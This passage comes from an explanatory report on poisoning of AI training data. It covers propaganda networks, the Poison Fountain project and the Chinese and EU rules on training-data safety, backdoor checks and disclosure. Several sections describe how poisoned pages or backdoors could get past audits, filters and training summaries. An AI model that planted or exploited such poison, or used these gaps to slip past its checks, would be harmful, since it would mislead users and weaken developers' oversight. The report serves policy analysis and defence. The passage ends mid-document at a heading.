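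- **Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media.** Many of its pages need a browser to load their text, so Common Crawl had stored them without it. The model did reproduce a press release from Chinese state television that was readable without a browser.

Propaganda therefore did enter the training data of a major model. This is a weaker claim than DFRLab's conclusion that someone has already "compromised" the training data of language models. The RT article may have appeared in the corpus many times because other sites quoted it, and a model that can recite an article when given its opening does not necessarily repeat the article's claims when answering a user's question. The Doppelgänger result also shows that thousands of archived pages can leave no detectable trace.

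Pravda's articles could reach a corpus through other sites too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents Wikipedia contributors citing the network's sites. A developer who blocked every Pravda domain would still collect the claims in those Wikipedia articles.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, is an open attempt to damage models through their training data. The project gives website owners links to hide in their pages. These links lead AI crawlers to an almost endless supply of corrupted text, including code with logic errors and other bugs (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The organisers are anonymous. One told the technology site The Register that the members work for major American AI companies, but outsiders cannot easily check this. Their stated aim is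 to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they consider a threat to humanity.

There is no public evidence that they have damaged any model. The filtering tests by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that much of the project's code could reach a corpus. The tests do not show how many site owners have joined or what a model would learn from it.

The project's aim also makes its task harder, because general damage, unlike a backdoor, seems to depend on the share of corrupted text. The organisers would probably need to supply a substantial part of a large model's corpus to make the model noticeably worse at everything. They might have more success with narrow technical subjects that have little other coverage online, though this is also untested. The wider movement was still active in August 2026, when TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*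 described it as both a protest and a security concern.

### Poisoned models and ordinary malware

Anyone can upload models and datasets to public repositories such as Hugging Face, and many companies build on what they find there. JFrog, a software security company, found that about 70 percent of organisations let their AI developers download datasets directly from public registries, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025). This exposes them to two different kinds of attack. Some model file formats can contain malware, which is code that attacks the computer of whoever runs it. Poisoned data or parameters change what a model outputs, and virus scanners don't detect them because they contain no code to run.

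Public reports often fail to separate the two. The Ukrainian Week reports that uploads of malicious data to open repositories rose 156 percent in a year, but does not state who counted them, how many there were at the start or what they did. It also cites an unnamed survey in which 26 percent of American and British organisations had experienced data poisoning. That figure is hard to believe if respondents meant changes to a model's behaviour, because a poisoned model can pass ordinary tests. Some may have counted malware, or false text that a chatbot had found online.

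Xiao Xinguang, chairman of the Chinese security company Antiy, is clearer about the difference. Xiao told Guo that recent attacks through stores of "skills", add-ons that give AI agents new abilities, had involved executable malicious code as well as harmful content, and so threatened users' computers. Such attacks don't require poisoning a training corpus. Neither account identifies a downloaded dataset or model that was poisoned and went on to affect users.

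### Has anyone poisoned a frontier model?

Nobody has publicly shown that deliberately poisoned pretraining data altered a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable systems of its time). The closest cases are the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" and the Chinese state-coordinated text studied by Waight and colleagues, but neither involved a known attacker targeting the models. Both cases show that false or slanted web text can get through a commercial developer's filters and influence the finished model, so an attacker's text presumably could too.

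How reassuring the lack of reports should be depends on how likely a successful attack would be to become public. In terms of probability,

odds of an attack after hearing nothing = odds before × *P*(no report | attack) / *P*(no report | no attack)

Suppose someone puts the chance that a successful attack has happened at 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) and thinks one attack in ten would come to light. Leaving aside false reports, the lack of any report multiplies the odds by 0.9, which lowers the chance only to about 18 percent. Both starting figures are invented, but the true share of attacks that come to light may not be much higher than one in ten. A backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses its trigger, and its author has good reason to keep quiet. Outsiders cannot search most commercial training data, and a developer who found poison might prefer to remove it without announcing it.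 Text planted in 2025 may also have reached only models released since then, or none yet.

The lack of reports is better evidence against crude attacks than against subtle ones. If poisoned data had made a widely used chatbot tell everyone that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, pharmacists would probably have noticed the error, though they might well have mistaken it for an ordinary hallucination.

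## What does China require of training data, and how does it enforce this?

China expects providers of public generative AI services to sample every source of training data, filter everything they collect, record where the data came from and check their models for backdoors. The detailed rules are in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025. The standard is voluntary, but it supports the filing that providers usually have to make with the state to offer a chatbot to the public.

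### How a voluntary standard gains force

The binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, published in February 2024, sets out how to test a service and has a chapter on corpus safety. Providers should assess their service against every provision of the standard, mark each as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and submit the report when they file. They may do the assessment themselves or hire an outside agency.

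GB/T 45654 adopts most of these rules. According to its introduction, it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation, mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A provider that ignored it would presumably have to convince the regulator another way that its training data was acceptable. Neither document specifies that one failed item blocks a filing, so the regulator seems to have some discretion.

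Many services go through this process. The law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT Bi-monthly Update* (2025) reports that the regulator announced 93 newly filed and 74 registered services in the summer of 2025. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration reported that Huawei had added a filing check to its app store's review, so an app that hasn't filed may struggle to reach users even if no official notices it.

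The 2024 document also affected developers with no public service of their own, because a company building on another developer's foundation model had to choose one already filed with the regulator. GB/T 45654 omits this clause. It covers only services offered to the public, so it would not apply to a hospital that trained a model solely for its own doctors.

Companies subject to the rules helped draft the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, alongside universities and state institutes. Even so, CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

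### Testing a source before and after collection

Before collecting from a source, a provider checks a random sample for "illegal and unhealthy" information. If more than 5 percent of the content contains such information, the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, the provider samples the data again and may not use the source for training if it exceeds the same limit. The second check is useful because a site can change, or the crawler can collect pages unlike those in the first sample.

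A source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset, and the choice of unit can determine whether material is excluded. If 6 percent of a forum's posts break the rules, the provider must exclude the whole forum, including the posts that comply. The same posts could still enter as part of a large open dataset that is below 5 percent overall, though the provider would then have to filter them.

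The standard sets no minimum size for these samples. Suppose 8 percent of a site's pages are unacceptable and the provider checks 100 of them. The site passes if five or fewer of the 100 are bad, which happens about 18 percent of the time. If the provider checked 1,000 pages, the site would almost never pass. An assessor who later reviews the provider's records checks at least 10 percent of them, but that doesn't make up for original samples that were too small.

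Providers must also use several sources for each language and each type of data, such as text or images. The standard does not specify how many sources are needed or limit how much one source may contribute. Data from outside mainland China, including data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must be "reasonably combined" with domestic data, again without a set ratio. Domestic text may be hard to find in quantity. Zhang Xi, a professor of cyberspace security in Beijing, told Zou that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of the data in the world's large-model datasets. Zhang said the shortage drives developers to use machine-translated and synthetic text, which makes pollution worse. A rule that pushed them to use more domestic data could therefore lower the quality of that data.

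The records a provider needs depend on how it obtained the data:

- For open datasets, it must comply with the licence or hold written authorisation.
- For data it collects itself, it needs collection records. It may not take pages whose owners have forbidden crawling, for instance through the robots.txt file that many sites use for this.
- For data it buys, it needs a contract and the seller's commitments on source, quality and safety, with supporting material, and it must review all of these. If the seller can't supply them, the provider may not use the data.
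- For users' conversations, it needs a record that each user agreed. Users must also have an easy way to refuse, such as a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen.

A note in the standard is relevant to the expired domains that Carlini and colleagues bought. If a dataset is a list of links, the provider must treat whatever it downloads from them as data it collected itself, so it can't rely on the list's publisher to have checked the content.

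### What counts as unsafe

Appendix A of the standard lists 31 kinds of risk in five groups. The 29 kinds in the first four groups define "illegal and unhealthy" information.

| Group | Kinds | Examples | Counts towards the 5 percent limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or obscenity, spreading false and harmful information | Yes |
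| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | Yes |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | Yes |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy, defamation, endangering someone's health | Yes |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, content too unreliable to help the user | No |

The last group concerns services such as medical information, counselling and finance. Because the limit doesn't cover this group, a source full of harmless factual errors can pass. The false claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin would arguably count as false and harmful information, or as endangering someone's health, but only if whoever checked the page knew the claim was wrong.

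The list of forbidden keywords a provider uses for checking should contain at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each kind of risk in the first group and 100 for each in the second. Privacy, copyright and health have no minimum. The provider should update the list at least weekly. Its classification models, which are trained to sort text into categories, should cover all 31 kinds of risk.

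### What the audit measures

Providers must also filter all training data before using it, even data from sources that pass the source test. They can use keywords, classifiers, human spot checks or other methods. Appendix B gives methods for assessing the result. It is labelled "for reference", so an assessor could in principle use other methods, but it contains the only figures for how clean the data has to be.

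| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Content, by hand | 4,000 items of each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Content, by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Origin of data the provider collected | 1,000 items | Collection records for all |
| Owners' bans on collection | 100 of the sampled items | No banned data |
| Personal information in the whole corpus | 4,000 items | Consent or another legal basis wherever it appears |
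| Backdoors | None given | A plan for detecting and handling them, and records of doing so |

The assessor draws the 4,000 items at random, so the check by hand is fairly precise about the corpus as a whole. If 4 percent of the corpus is unacceptable, the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0031

or 0.31 percentage points. The sample will usually come within about 0.6 points of the true share, and this hardly depends on the size of the corpus. For a corpus with as many web pages as Olmo 3's mix, 4,000 items would be about one page in 790,000, and the estimate would be just as good.

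The audit is also stricter than the source test. If exactly 5 percent of a corpus were unacceptable, the sample would contain 200 unacceptable items on average. The limit is 160, so the corpus would pass about one time in 500. A provider therefore can't fill its corpus from sources just under the 5 percent limit without filtering them. Both tests measure how common unacceptable content is, which is a different problem from finding a few planted documents. A later section tests the thresholds against known attacks.

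The higher pass mark for software is probably less strict than it looks. Software finds only what its keywords and classifiers can recognise, so it may miss text that a person would reject. The standard calls for providers to use classifiers both to filter data and to assess what a model writes, but it doesn't require a separate classifier for the audit. If a provider removed everything its classifier flagged and then audited the rest with the same classifier, it would be guaranteed to score close to 100 percent. The manual check is better evidence, provided the people doing it did not also tune the filter.

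The meaning of "acceptable" is also slightly unclear here. The standard defines its pass rate only for model-generated text, where all 31 kinds of risk count. For training data, the filtering rule refers to illegal and unhealthy information, which suggests that only 29 of the 31 kinds count. On this narrower reading, an item would never fail for gross inaccuracy alone.

### Rules for annotators

The checks on annotators are closer to ordinary quality control. Providers must train and test annotators, and authorise only those who pass. No one may both label and review data in the same task.

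Examples that teach the model to do a task must be accurate, objective and diverse, and the provider checks a sample of each batch by hand. It has the batch annotated again if it finds inaccurate content, and discards the batch if it finds illegal or unhealthy content. At least one reviewer approves every example meant to make the model's answers safer. The provider should also store these safety examples separately, but this is optional in the assessment.

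These rules address Hershkovitz's concern about hostile annotators more directly than the web-data rules do. An annotator acting alone would have to get bad labels past a colleague. For task examples, though, the colleague may see only a sample, and the standard doesn't specify its size. A group that included reviewers would face fewer obstacles.

### How an assessor checks for backdoors

GB/T 45654 requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, a requirement absent from National Technical Committee 260's 2024 document. Providers must deal promptly with any they find, for example by fine-tuning or by machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data. The standard doesn't define "regularly" or name a detection method.

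Under Appendix B, the assessor checks this duty by reviewing documents. The provider passes this item if its technical plans include measures for detecting and handling backdoors and its training records show that it carried them out. The assessor doesn't run the model, try possible triggers or judge whether the provider's method could find a backdoor.

For the model's ordinary answers, by contrast, Appendix B has the assessor test the model. People check its answers to at least 1,000 questions, software checks its answers to another sample of at least 1,000, and 90 percent of the answers in each sample must be free of the listed risks. A practical reason for the difference is that an assessor can write a question about terrorism or gender but doesn't know an attacker's trigger. Still, the assessor could have trained a small model with a known backdoor and asked the provider's team to find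 it, which would at least have measured how good the team's detection method was. As it stands, a company with a weak detector can fully meet the requirement if its records are in order.

### Content control or a baseline for quality?

One reading of these rules is that they extend censorship from what people post to what machines learn. The 2024 document strongly supports this reading because it takes its definition of illegal and unhealthy information from China's rules on online content. It also barred providers from training on information that the state had blocked under its cybersecurity rules. GB/T 45654 drops that clause but puts inciting subversion and harming the national image at the top of its list of risks.

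The other reading is that the rules set a minimum standard of data management. A developer in any country might want varied sources, valid licences, consent for personal data, trained annotators and a record of where each page came from. Shen Yang of Tsinghua University made the quality argument to Zou, comparing polluted training data to "cooking with spoiled ingredients". The 2025 text moved towards such a standard. It added the backdoor inspection, and CSET notes that it has much more detail than an earlier draft on excluding personal information and copyrighted work used without permission.

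Both readings are right, but about different clauses. The standard lists harm to the national image without requiring that the text be false, so a true statement that embarrasses the government can count against a source. A false statement counts only if it is also harmful. A filter built on this list therefore mainly controls content and only partly improves accuracy. The rules on records and annotators work much the same whatever a government chooses to prohibit.

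The standard also requires tests of finished models, which give providers a strong reason to control what the models learn about politically sensitive subjects. A provider must build a set of at least 500 questions that its model should answer, including some on China's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions sampled from this set, and its answers must be acceptable, so the provider can't avoid political trouble by having it decline every sensitive question.

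The two aims can also conflict. Appendix A would not exclude the scripted newspaper articles that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, but it might well exclude text criticising the same officials. Filtering out one side of an argument makes the other side a larger share of what remains, so a corpus could pass every check and still bias a model trained on it.

Chinese experts don't always separate these aims either. Zhang, who raised the shortage of Chinese text, also described malicious poisoning as injecting content contrary to core socialist values. Zhang's example was foreign models that produced separatist content about Tibet. Those models may simply have learned from foreign writing on the subject, which would not be poisoning in Hershkovitz's sense.

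### What the two companion standards add

Two further standards, both finalised in April 2025, add detail to parts of this scheme. GB/T 45652 covers pretraining and fine-tuning data, and GB/T 45674 covers annotation. By November 2025, CSET had found no public full text of either. It has translated the 2024 draft of GB/T 45652, which gives a good idea of what the committee intended, though the final version may differ.

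The draft requires more detailed provenance records than GB/T 45654 does. Every sample must carry a label giving its source, such as the address of a web page, or the service and user identification number for a user's conversation. An assessor checks the labels on at least 100 samples from each type of source. If a developer later learned that a site had published planted articles, it could find every sample with that address and remove it before the next training run. If the developer had recorded only that the data came from Common Crawl, it would have to search the text. The labels wouldn't show which site to suspect or help with a model already trained.

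For AI-written text, the label must also give the version of the model or service and the date. This would help somewhat against the hidden traits that Cloud and colleagues found, but the draft doesn't require the label to show whether anyone had first fine-tuned the model or given it special instructions.

The draft tells providers to monitor the data for defects and vulnerabilities, control access to it, log important operations and prepare for emergencies. These measures would make it harder for an intruder to alter a stored corpus unnoticed. The draft names data poisoning as a risk but sets no test for it. Its content audit uses the same sample sizes and pass marks as GB/T 45654's, and clearly counts 29 kinds of risk.

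GB/T 45674 supplements the annotator rules with more detail. GB/T 45654 refers readers to it when annotation is their main concern, and the draft of GB/T 45652 requires anyone labelling fine-tuning data to comply with it.

### The state security warning of August 2025

Chinese officials began to discuss poisoning more publicly before the main standard took effect. In an article published on its WeChat account on 5 August 2025, the Ministry of State Security called contaminated training data a fundamental challenge to AI safety. The article's best-known figure, an 11.2 percent rise in harmful output, very probably comes from Alber and colleagues' medical experiments. The ministry also warned of "recursive pollution", in which false text written by one model enters the training data of the next and errors accumulate.

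According to Zou, the ministry listed market manipulation, public panic and dangerous medical mistakes among the possible results. It proposed closer supervision of sources under existing cybersecurity and data protection laws, risk assessments and systematic data cleaning. It announced no new legal duty. The warning covered both deliberate poisoning and ordinary bad data. Treating them together makes sense for data cleaning but is less helpful for an investigator, who has to know whether someone poisoned the data.

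The experts Zou interviewed differed somewhat in emphasis. Shen thought that attempts to manipulate AI systems were usually isolated rather than coordinated, but that together they could erode public trust. Zhang wanted stronger measures, including a criminal offence of malicious data poisoning and liability for developers, data suppliers and operators whose negligence allowed contamination. Zhang also cited a study in which 5,000 invented medical records raised misdiagnosis rates by 73 percent. That figure is of little use for judging the risk to a large language model without the study's name or the size of its dataset.

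### The campaign of 2026

The Cyberspace Administration began its first campaign against misuse of AI in 2025. *China Launches Special Campaign* (2025), by the American law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, describes a three-month drive against illegal AI applications, unlabelled AI content, rumours and pornography. On 30 April 2026, six weeks after China Central Television's broadcast on paid chatbot recommendations, the regulator began a broader, four-month campaign. *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, lists data poisoning among the new targets.

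The campaign's first phase dealt with AI services. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists its targets as failure to file models, weak security review, unsafe training data practices, data poisoning and poor labelling of AI content. The second phase turned to harmful content, such as impersonation and material that violates children's rights. English-language readers could easily have missed that the campaign covered poisoning. *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on a government website, mentions the security of training datasets but not poisoning by name, and gives more space to distorted classics and "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content.

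The Cyberspace Administration published results for the first phase in July 2026, and the Cyberspace Administration followed with the second in September.

| Action | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI products, websites or apps dealt with | More than 14,000 | More than 2,400 |
| Items of illegal content removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
| Accounts dealt with | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
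| AI goods taken off sale | More than 1,300 | Not given |
| Open datasets removed | 9 | Not given |

Officials in Zhejiang had companies correct problems with corpus safety and data poisoning, using better analysis of meaning and frequent regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything. Jiangsu opened a channel for public tips on five kinds of violation, including poisoning. DeepSeek added anomaly-detection algorithms to its data collection and preprocessing to keep malicious samples from secretly manipulating its models. This is a more direct defence than a keyword list, at least in aim. The regulator's notice gives no detection rate or number of samples caught, so it is unclear how well the algorithms work.

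### What the results leave out

The nine datasets are the most relevant figure and the least explained. The regulator calls them "non-compliant" but doesn't name them, identify who published them or specify what was wrong. They could have contained poison, obscenity, political material, private information or pirated books, all of which the standard prohibits. The regulator also doesn't say in the notice whether anyone had trained a model on them. Removing a dataset from a public site stops new downloads, but it doesn't change copies developers already have or models already trained on it.

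The larger totals are not much more informative, because they combine every kind of violation. A website with an unfiled chatbot and one that sold poisoning services would each count as one product. The regulator did not publish the number of poisoning cases, investigations or penalties, or the number of tips that Jiangsu received, so the figures don't show whether it found any poisoned corpora.

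The second-phase notice describes seven groups of cases, none involving poisoning or training data. The cases include altered versions of classic novels, fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities, disturbing videos for children and software that runs social media accounts automatically. The notice also says that the operators of Doubao, Qwen and other chatbots had tightened their review of raw training text, but it gives no results. Poisoning was a target of the first phase but not the second, so its absence from these cases is weak evidence that the regulator found none.

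Even if officials published a total number of AI poisoning cases, readers would need to know how they defined poisoning. A June 2026 commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, defined it as mixing malicious or false data into a model's training data. But its main example was the trade in chatbot recommendations, which appears to work mostly through live search. If officials count cases in the same way, most of them could be generative engine optimization (GEO) campaigns that never reached a training corpus.

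The same commentary acknowledged that standards, rules on responsibility and methods of supervision were still developing. It urged the authorities to clarify who is responsible for data and to set penalties for violations. It was published nearly three years after the Interim Measures and seven months after GB/T 45654 took effect.

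## What do European Union law and the British and European standards require?

The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning in one article, which covers only "high-risk" systems and will not apply before December 2027. Providers of the models behind general chatbots already have duties under the Act, but none of these duties clearly requires them to keep poisoned pages out of pretraining data. A British code and the European standard based on it address poisoned web data directly, but both are voluntary.

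The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. A system is a finished product, and whether it is high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it for. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring, as well as products such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and companies build products on it.

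A tool sold to hospitals to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations would probably count as a medical device and therefore as high-risk. An ordinary chatbot has no stated medical purpose, so the high-risk rules probably don't apply when a patient asks it about ibuprofen and warfarin. This difference would remain even if both products used the same model and gave the same wrong answer because of the same planted page.

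### High-risk systems: Articles 15 and 10

Article 15(5), as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" manipulation of the training dataset (data poisoning) or of "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning). Unlike China's GB/T 45654, the article sets no sample size or pass mark.

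The wording fits a planted web page fairly well, because whoever publishes the page is trying to manipulate the dataset. A crawler that collects whatever it finds is arguably vulnerable, although a provider could object that the publisher broke into nothing and so exploited no vulnerability. Hostile annotators are a harder case, because the provider authorised them to work on the data. The scripted newspaper articles that Waight and colleagues studied probably fall outside the paragraph, because their writers were not attacking a model. Retrieval poisoning is closer to what the article calls adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model make a mistake.

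Accidents such as scanning errors fall under Article 15(4), which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that "robustness" in machine learning research covers unwanted changes in output from both adversarial and accidental causes, including changes to training data. Article 15, however, deals with the two kinds of cause separately. A provider that finds a false claim in its data may therefore not know which paragraph applies until it knows who put the claim there and why.

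Article 10 regulates data quality, whatever the cause of a defect. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to manage how they collect, label and clean training data, to track its origin and to examine it for bias. The data must be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. The claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin is an error whoever wrote it, so Article 10 covers it in an honest forum post as well as on a planted page. It is less clear how the article would apply to a backdoor, because the documents that plant one may contain no false statement.

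Most companies that sell a prescription checker will license or download a general-purpose model, and perhaps fine-tune it, rather than pretrain their own. Article 10 clearly covers their fine-tuning data. For the pretraining data, they have to look to Article 15's words about pre-trained components. Those words are awkward here because a company that uses the model unchanged does no training, so it arguably has no component "used in training". The same paragraph of Article 15 also mentions "model flaws", which may well cover this case.

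Even so, the company can't inspect trillions of tokens it has never held. It can test the model and ask the supplier questions. Article 25 requires suppliers to agree in writing to give the provider of a high-risk system the information and help it needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026 and made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

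### General-purpose models: Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to every provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to keep the documentation or give information to those companies unless the model poses systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary.

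Article 53's requirement for technical documentation is the most relevant to poisoning. The documentation must cover where the data came from, how the provider filtered it and what the provider did to detect unsuitable sources. But the article only requires the provider to describe these measures and sets no minimum for them. A provider that trained on poisoned pages and documented its sources correctly would have complied.

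Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each training token. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained, this gives

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>

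which is about 500 times below the threshold. The models that Alber and colleagues corrupted with vaccine misinformation were smaller still. So the presumption would not cover any of the models in those pretraining experiments, although the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, the people who drafted the official guidance on these duties wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have them.

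Those providers must test their models, including with adversarial methods, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents, which a later section covers together with product liability. They must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

### Does anyone have to keep poison out of a general chatbot's pretraining data?

No article states such a duty. The closest is the cybersecurity duty in Article 55, but it is unclear whether protecting "the model" includes checking the public web pages it is trained on.

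The AI Act's requirement to protect models can reasonably be read to cover training data. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that this protection could involve securing datasets as well as parameters and servers, and that it should last for the model's whole lifecycle. This reading also makes sense because an attacker who plants a backdoor in the data compromises the model.

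The case against this reading is that the legislators named data poisoning in Article 15 but not in Article 55. The same recital mostly covers leaks, theft, unauthorised access and attempts to get around safety measures, all of which happen to a model or data the provider already holds. A page about warfarin on someone else's website is not part of the provider's infrastructure. On balance, the wording supports a duty to stop an intruder from altering a stored corpus much better than it supports a duty to find pages that were hostile when the crawler collected them.

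Providers of these models might also have to act under the duty to reduce systemic risks. If a provider concluded that a backdoor could turn its coding agent against thousands of companies, it would presumably have to address that risk, including its source in the training data. A wrong answer about one drug combination is less likely to count as a systemic risk, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can repeat a false claim just as easily.

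Even these arguments do not apply to a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk level. Article 53 imposes transparency and copyright duties on its provider, but the Act does not require the provider to secure the training data.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, the Commission offers providers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. Independent experts drafted the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

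In August 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way. The Omnibus notes that the codes have limited legal effect and that signing one creates no presumption of compliance.

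The security commitment in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) targets "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". Most of its detailed measures protect the model's parameters, for example by encrypting them and keeping a register of every copy. The measures mention training data once, under insider threats, where signatories are to check it "for indications of tampering" to reduce the risk of sabotage. Signatories may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in a report to the AI Office.

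The chapter defines insider threats as hostile operations by people or AI systems "with access to sensitive organisational resources", so the term doesn't cover a stranger who publishes a false page about warfarin. A signatory could reasonably claim that comparing hashes counts as checking for tampering, but this would not reveal pages poisoned before the signatory collected them. A careful signatory might also look for planted text, but the chapter doesn't specify which signs to look for, how much data to check or how often to check it.

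The Code has signatories prepare for an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the company. The listed measures would mostly keep such a group off the network and away from the parameters. Someone who only publishes web pages doesn't need network access and can spend far less, as the $5 cost of Alber and colleagues' articles suggests.

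The Code's security commitment exempts any model less capable than at least one openly downloadable model. This exemption also makes more sense for theft than for poisoning, because few people would bother to steal such a model, while a backdoor in it could still harm its users.

A separate safety commitment lists filtering and cleaning training data as the first of eight examples of measures that a signatory might choose. The chapter gives the example of data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Signatories must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators, who should receive relevant training data where appropriate. These evaluations could help to find poison that affects every user, but probably not a backdoor.

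### What could an outsider learn from the training summary?

People outside the company and the AI Office have to rely mainly on the public summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers must use the Commission's template and publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market. The summary lists large public datasets, describes private ones, and covers data from users and synthetic data. For scraped data, it gives the crawlers' names, the collection period and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

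This would help an investigator in some cases. If researchers found poison in a large public dataset, the summaries would show which providers had used it. The collection period could rule out a suspect page, since a claim first published in March 2026 cannot be in text collected by December 2025. The summary might also reveal a propaganda site such as the English-language Pravda site, which is far larger than most domains and could well rank in the top tenth. However, a provider that took its web pages from Common Crawl instead of running its own crawler could apparently name only the archive, so outsiders would not see which domains it had used.

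A small attack would leave no visible sign in the summary. If someone put one poisoned page on each of 250 domains chosen at random, about 225 of the domains would fall outside the top tenth and would not be listed. The other 25 would be listed, but the summary would not identify the poisoned pages. If a malicious edit reached a Wikipedia snapshot, the summary would show only that the provider had used Wikipedia. The template does not ask for page addresses, hashes or samples of text.

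The Commission designed the template mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, while protecting trade secrets. A security researcher would want more detail, but a complete list of domains would also make it easier for an attacker to choose which expired ones to buy.

A model's history may also be hard to trace through these summaries. A company that modifies someone else's model describes only the data it added and refers readers to the original model's summary. If the original was on the market before August 2025, it may not have a summary until August 2027. Even then, its provider may omit information that is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, as long as it states and justifies the gaps. Providers that continue training a model update its summary every six months, or sooner if new data materially changes it, so a recent version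 may have been trained on sources not yet listed.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. A few weeks before that date, the Omnibus postponed them, but it did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Articles 53 and 55, for new general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
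| Articles 53 and 55, for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15, for listed uses such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15, for regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The Commission can now fine a provider that fails to publish a summary of its training data up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The only article that names data poisoning, however, is not yet enforceable.

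The company selling our hypothetical prescription checker would have until August 2028 to comply, and possibly longer. If it has put one unit of that type and model on the market by then, it can keep selling the same product without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. If it replaced the underlying model with a newly trained one, it would have to consider whether this was a significant change. This matters for poisoning because a new model can bring new poison even when the rest of the product stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

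The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Articles 10 and 15 for certain regulated products if other EU laws on those products protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where this applies, so it is still uncertain what the duty to prevent poisoning will finally require for medical tools.

Enforcement powers have grown. The AI Office generally supervises an AI system when the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, as with many leading chatbots. During an inspection, officials from the Office may examine and copy the company's data. The Office can also order a company to keep data the Office needs for an investigation, which could stop the company from deleting a training corpus. But officials would still need to suspect a breach of the Act before investigating, and poisoned pretraining data may not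 amount to one.

### The missing CEN-CENELEC standards

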